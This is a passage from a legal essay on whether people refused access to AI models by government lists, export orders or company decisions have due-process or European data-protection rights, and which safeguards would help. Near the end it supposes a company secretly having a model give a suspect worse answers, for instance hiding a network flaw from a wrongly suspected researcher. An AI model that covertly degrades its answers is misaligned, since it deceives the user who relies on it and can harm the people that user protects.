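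The third possibility is that the company refused Maya because she was on a government list. The closest precedent for a compulsory list is a 1971 Supreme Court case about alcohol sales. A Wisconsin police chief had put up notices in liquor shops forbidding them to sell to a woman he considered an excessive drinker. Although the shops were private, the Court held that the government had branded her and owed her notice and a hearing. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit applied similar reasoning to Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker on the Pentagon's public list of Chinese military companies.

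A law that made AI companies refuse everyone on a list would be much like the Wisconsin law, except that the list would probably be secret. Secrecy weakened the travellers' case in *Elhady*, because the government had not publicly disparaged them.

If companies may ignore the list, it is open to dispute whether the government or the company is responsible for a refusal. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of objectionable titles, because the supposedly advisory lists came with police visits and talk of prosecution. But in 2024 it rejected a suit by people who blamed federal officials for the removal of their social media posts, partly because the platforms had their own reasons for removing posts. HSF Kramer sees similar pressure behind the government's voluntary model reviews, and AI companies might find a voluntary list just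 as hard to decline. Maya would need evidence of such pressure. She might do better to sue the agency that listed her, since its decision is a government act whatever the company does.

### Is access to a model a protected interest?

Due process applies only when the government takes away life, liberty or property, so Maya has to show that her access to the model counts as liberty or property.

The *Latif* judge protected international air travel because the plaintiffs often had no practical alternative, while the *Elhady* court did not protect people who could still fly after a search. By that reasoning, courts might protect someone banned from every powerful model, but probably not someone who lost access to only one. Even someone under a complete ban would have less precedent to rely on, because courts were protecting the freedom to travel abroad decades before anyone was on a no-fly list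 and have no similar tradition of protecting access to software.

Maya could also cite *Packingham v. North Carolina*, a 2017 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a state law that made it a crime for registered sex offenders to use social media sites that children could join. The Court ruled without dissent, because the law cut people off from some of the main places where they could read news, look for work and argue about politics. Unlike the people covered by that law, Maya has no criminal conviction, and she too may use AI to find and write things she has a right to read and say.

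However, social media users talk to one another, while Maya mostly uses the model to do a job. Courts have not settled how far a model's output counts as speech. The justices also objected to the breadth of North Carolina's law and suggested that a state could ban something narrower, such as contacting a child. An order that barred Maya from one hacking tool but let her use an ordinary chatbot would be closer to that narrower ban.

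She may have a better argument that the refusal interferes with her job. The Supreme Court has long recognised a right to follow one's chosen occupation without unreasonable government interference. In 1959 it sided with William Greene, an aeronautical engineer who lost his security clearance, and with it his career, on the word of informants he could not question. It ruled that neither Congress nor the president had authorised such a procedure, and did not decide whether the Constitution forbade it. But courts usually ask whether the government has shut someone out of an occupation, and losing access to one tool rarely does that.

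Legion's argument sounds more like a property claim. Legion says it had a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, as quoted in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Such a right depends on the contract's terms, and a customer whose contract lets the AI company withdraw a model at any time has little legal right to keep using it.

All these arguments are weaker if the person can use other models. During the June shutdown, customers could still use Anthropic's other models or go to competitors. Legion still called the harm "existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), arguing that AI advances so fast that a company cannot catch up after a suspension. Maya could make a similar argument if a weaker model misses flaws that a better one would find. And if she can easily get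 equally good help elsewhere, the government gains little security by refusing her.

A court would probably protect a person against an indefinite government ban that every company had to enforce, particularly if it ended her career, but probably not against losing access to one of several models.

### How a court might weigh Maya's case

Suppose the ban is of the first kind, and an agency put Maya on a compulsory list because her account had probed a hospital's network. She can no longer do the work she trained for. Under the *Mathews* test, her private interest would weigh heavily, though perhaps less than that of a man who cannot fly home to his family.

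The risk of error is high if the agency saw only her requests. Her contract with the hospital would explain them, but she has no reason to send it until she knows what the agency suspects. Telling her and reading her reply would take the government little effort.

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how much a chance to reply can matter. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon feared that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during an operation. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that the government had violated due process by not asking the company first. Anthropic could have explained that it has no access to a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government produced no evidence that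 it does have access.

But the following month, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority thought the Pentagon had enough reason to see continuing to build Claude into its systems as a national security risk, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

The government's interest in Maya's case is strong too. If she is a criminal, a few more hours with the model might let her shut down a hospital. A court would therefore probably let the agency suspend her access before hearing from her, as long as it heard from her promptly afterwards. The court should be less willing to allow this if the agency had watched her for months, since it would have had time to hear from her first. She would probably not get to question witnesses, because the *Latif* plaintiffs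 did not.

### Foreign users

The Fifth Amendment gives every "person" in the United States a right to due process, whatever their nationality. That includes a Canadian engineer working in San Francisco on a temporary visa, even though the June directive covered her.

That right might not help the engineer much. In 2003 the Supreme Court ruled that Connecticut could put sex offenders on a public register without a hearing on whether they were still dangerous, because the register depended only on their convictions. Similarly, if a rule excludes all foreigners, proving that she is harmless would not help her. She would have to challenge the rule itself, and courts give the federal government wide latitude to treat foreigners differently. But if an agency singled her out as dangerous, she could ask for the same procedure as Maya.

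Foreigners abroad are worse off, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign citizens outside US territory have no constitutional rights. Americans living abroad keep theirs. In 2012 Rahinah Ibrahim overcame a similar objection because of her time at Stanford, but a foreign developer in Toronto whose only link to the United States is an account with an AI company would struggle to do the same. Legion's Canadian developers depend on their employer, a company in San Jose, to sue over its own losses.

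### Export orders in court

Anyone who loses access under an export order mostly cannot challenge it in court in the usual way. People who think a federal agency has acted unlawfully normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, as the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025) explains. But the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, in its section on procedure in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, exempts "the functions exercised under this subchapter" from that act's rules on making regulations, agency hearings and court review, with two exceptions. The exemption does not cover the Freedom of Information Act, so people can still ask for documents, though they may not get them.

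Very little court review is left, as *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo* (Katsas, 2022) shows. The Commerce Department had put a Chinese spinning mill on its Entity List, which cuts foreign firms off from American exports, because it believed the mill used forced labour, which the mill denied. Listing requires reasonable cause based on "specific and articulable facts", a standard similar to the one for watchlists. But the D.C. Circuit declined to examine those facts. It would step in only if the department had plainly broken a clear and mandatory limit in the statute, and it compared such claims to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football.

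This weakens Legion's case, which rests partly on the doubt about whether using a model remotely is an export. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export law because the existing rules had not traditionally covered it. In an ordinary lawsuit that doubt might be enough for Legion to win, but under the *Changji* standard the government needs only an arguable reading of the statute. The court may never decide the question, because the government lifted the order a week after Legion sued. Under *Fikre*, however, the government would have to show that it will not do the same again.

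Constitutional claims probably survive, because courts generally assume that Congress has left them alone unless it clearly says otherwise, and this section does not mention them. The mill had also alleged a due process violation, but that claim was not part of the appeal. In *Mullins v. Doe*, about temporary protection for migrants, the Supreme Court applied a broader ban on court review to non-constitutional claims, according to the National Law Review.

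Maya could therefore still argue that an export order denied her a fair procedure, but only if her access to the model is a protected interest. She might have to argue without seeing the evidence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *information sharing for purposes of judicial review* (2020) explains how the Commerce Department can show classified information to the judge alone.

### European rules on private refusals

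European law can govern a company's own decisions. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to American companies that offer services to people in the EU. Its Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or "similarly significant" effects on someone. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract requires it or the person explicitly agrees, but that person can then put their case to a human and contest the result.

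If Maya lived in Lyon and challenged the refusal under Article 22 of the GDPR, she would have to show that no human had played a real part in it and that it had seriously affected her. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeals court applied Article 22 to Uber's deactivation of drivers whom its software had flagged for suspected fraud, because staff involvement was little more than symbolic. A researcher who earns her living with a model could make a similar argument. Someone who uses it for recipes probably could not, and neither could the customers who lost access to Fable 5 in June, because Anthropic had made no individual decision about them.

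The GDPR also lets people ask for the data a company holds about them and for meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. Anthropic says it is the data controller for its identity checks, so it is responsible for answering these requests, even though Persona keeps the documents. The EU's top court ruled in 2025 that a company cannot refuse just by citing trade secrets, and that a regulator or court must weigh both sides' interests. A European user could therefore learn more from a company than an American selectee can from DHS TRIP.

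The Digital Services Act has more detailed rules on complaints, but they cover fewer AI services:

| Type of service | What a user can claim after a suspension over illegal or forbidden content | Does an AI service qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting service, which stores users' information | A statement of reasons | Perhaps, if it stores prompts and files; unsettled |
| Online platform, which also spreads that information to the public | Reasons, a free complaint that staff must oversee, and a non-binding outside settlement procedure | Probably not a private chatbot; more likely a public gallery of users' creations |

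Small companies are exempt from the platform rules. A chatbot that searches the web might also count as a search engine, but the complaint rules do not cover search engines. These rights concern what a user has typed or posted, so they might not help Maya if she had failed an identity check or her name had matched a list.

RUSI points out that the EU's AI Act gives European officials a published legal basis for obtaining access to models and evaluating them. But the Act does not give users a right of access.

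### Which safeguards would help?

Each of the safeguards below answers a failure in the aviation system, and there is a security objection to each.

| Safeguard | Failure in aviation | Security objection |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The *Latif* plaintiffs could not officially learn whether they were listed | A suspect learns that officials are watching him |
| Reasons | One man learned only that his trip to Yemen had raised concerns | Reasons can expose informants or show how to avoid detection |
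| Deadlines | Latif waited four and a half years for an answer | Foreign agencies may not reply in time |
| Independent reviewer | Agencies largely reviewed their own listings | More people see secrets, and outsiders may know less about the threat |
| Lawyer with security clearance | Khalid could not answer evidence that only the judges saw | The lawyer may reveal a secret by accident |
| Expiry of listings | The FBI kept people listed on outdated information | A dangerous person regains access because a renewal is late |
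| Published error counts | Outsiders cannot tell how often Secure Flight stops the wrong person | Attackers learn where the system is weak |

Notifying a person reveals less in an AI case than at an airport, because someone refused access to a model already knows that she cannot use it. But she may not know who decided. A message that distinguished between a technical fault, the company's own decision and a government list would at least show her where to complain.

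The objection is stronger when the measure is hidden. A company could leave a suspect's account open and pass his conversations to investigators, or secretly have the model give him worse answers. Telling him would defeat the purpose. But secretly worse answers could seriously harm someone wrongly suspected. For example, Maya might assure a hospital that its network was safe when the model had hidden a flaw from her.

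Reasons should also be easier to give than in aviation, because much of the evidence against an AI user is her own requests. Describing the activity and its date would let Maya find the right contract without exposing an informant. It might also teach a real attacker about the filters, so the company could leave out exactly what had triggered them. If the suspicion came from a foreign intelligence service, the government would be in the same position as in *Latif* and would have to write an unclassified summary. Courts can insist on some explanation. The D.C. Circuit partly overturned a ruling for the Pentagon because there was no publicly stated reason for calling a drone-maker a Chinese military company, according to Law360's *Drone-Maker Gets Partial Do-Over In Chinese Gov't Ties Suit*.

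Deadlines work best when an order expires if officials miss them. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes this for government orders against AI models. Officials would have 72 hours for an emergency review and 30 days for a written decision, and the order would lapse if they missed either deadline. The proposal is meant for a handful of models. Reviewing a list of people would take far more staff than the roughly 30 who, by Rasser's count, work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's model-testing body. If 100,000 people contested a refusal and each case took an hour, 30 reviewers would need about two years. Meanwhile, an automatic lapse would restore access to everyone still waiting, including any who are dangerous.

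A compromise would be to let listings expire unless a senior official signs an extension giving current reasons. The White House's 2013 power to move whole categories of people onto the No Fly List worked roughly like this. It had to be renewed every 30 days, so officials have accepted expiry even for emergencies. Expiry would also end refusals that newer technology had made pointless.

An independent reviewer must be able to change the decision, which inspectors general cannot do for a watchlist listing. The reviewer also needs protection from the people it reviews, which the watchlist's oversight board lacked. Rasser would give a new AI agency a protected budget and fixed terms for its leaders. He would also have it borrow experts from the National Security Agency, which partly answers the objection that outsiders know too little.

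Lawyers with security clearance make sense for long government bans that rest on classified evidence. The judge sees that evidence anyway, so the only added risk is that one more person knows the secret, and in return someone can challenge the evidence. Using these lawyers is slow and expensive, and a person doesn't need one to contest a company's decision to close a $20 subscription for spam.

Publishing error counts is the easiest of these measures. A company or agency could report each year how many people it refused, how many appealed and how many it let back in, without describing its filters. The Digital Services Act already requires larger online platforms to publish figures on complaints and reversals. The company or agency could give auditors its rate of missed threats in confidence, as with Secure Flight. A low number of reversals wouldn't necessarily mean few errors, though, since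 people who don't know why a company refused them are unlikely to write a convincing appeal.
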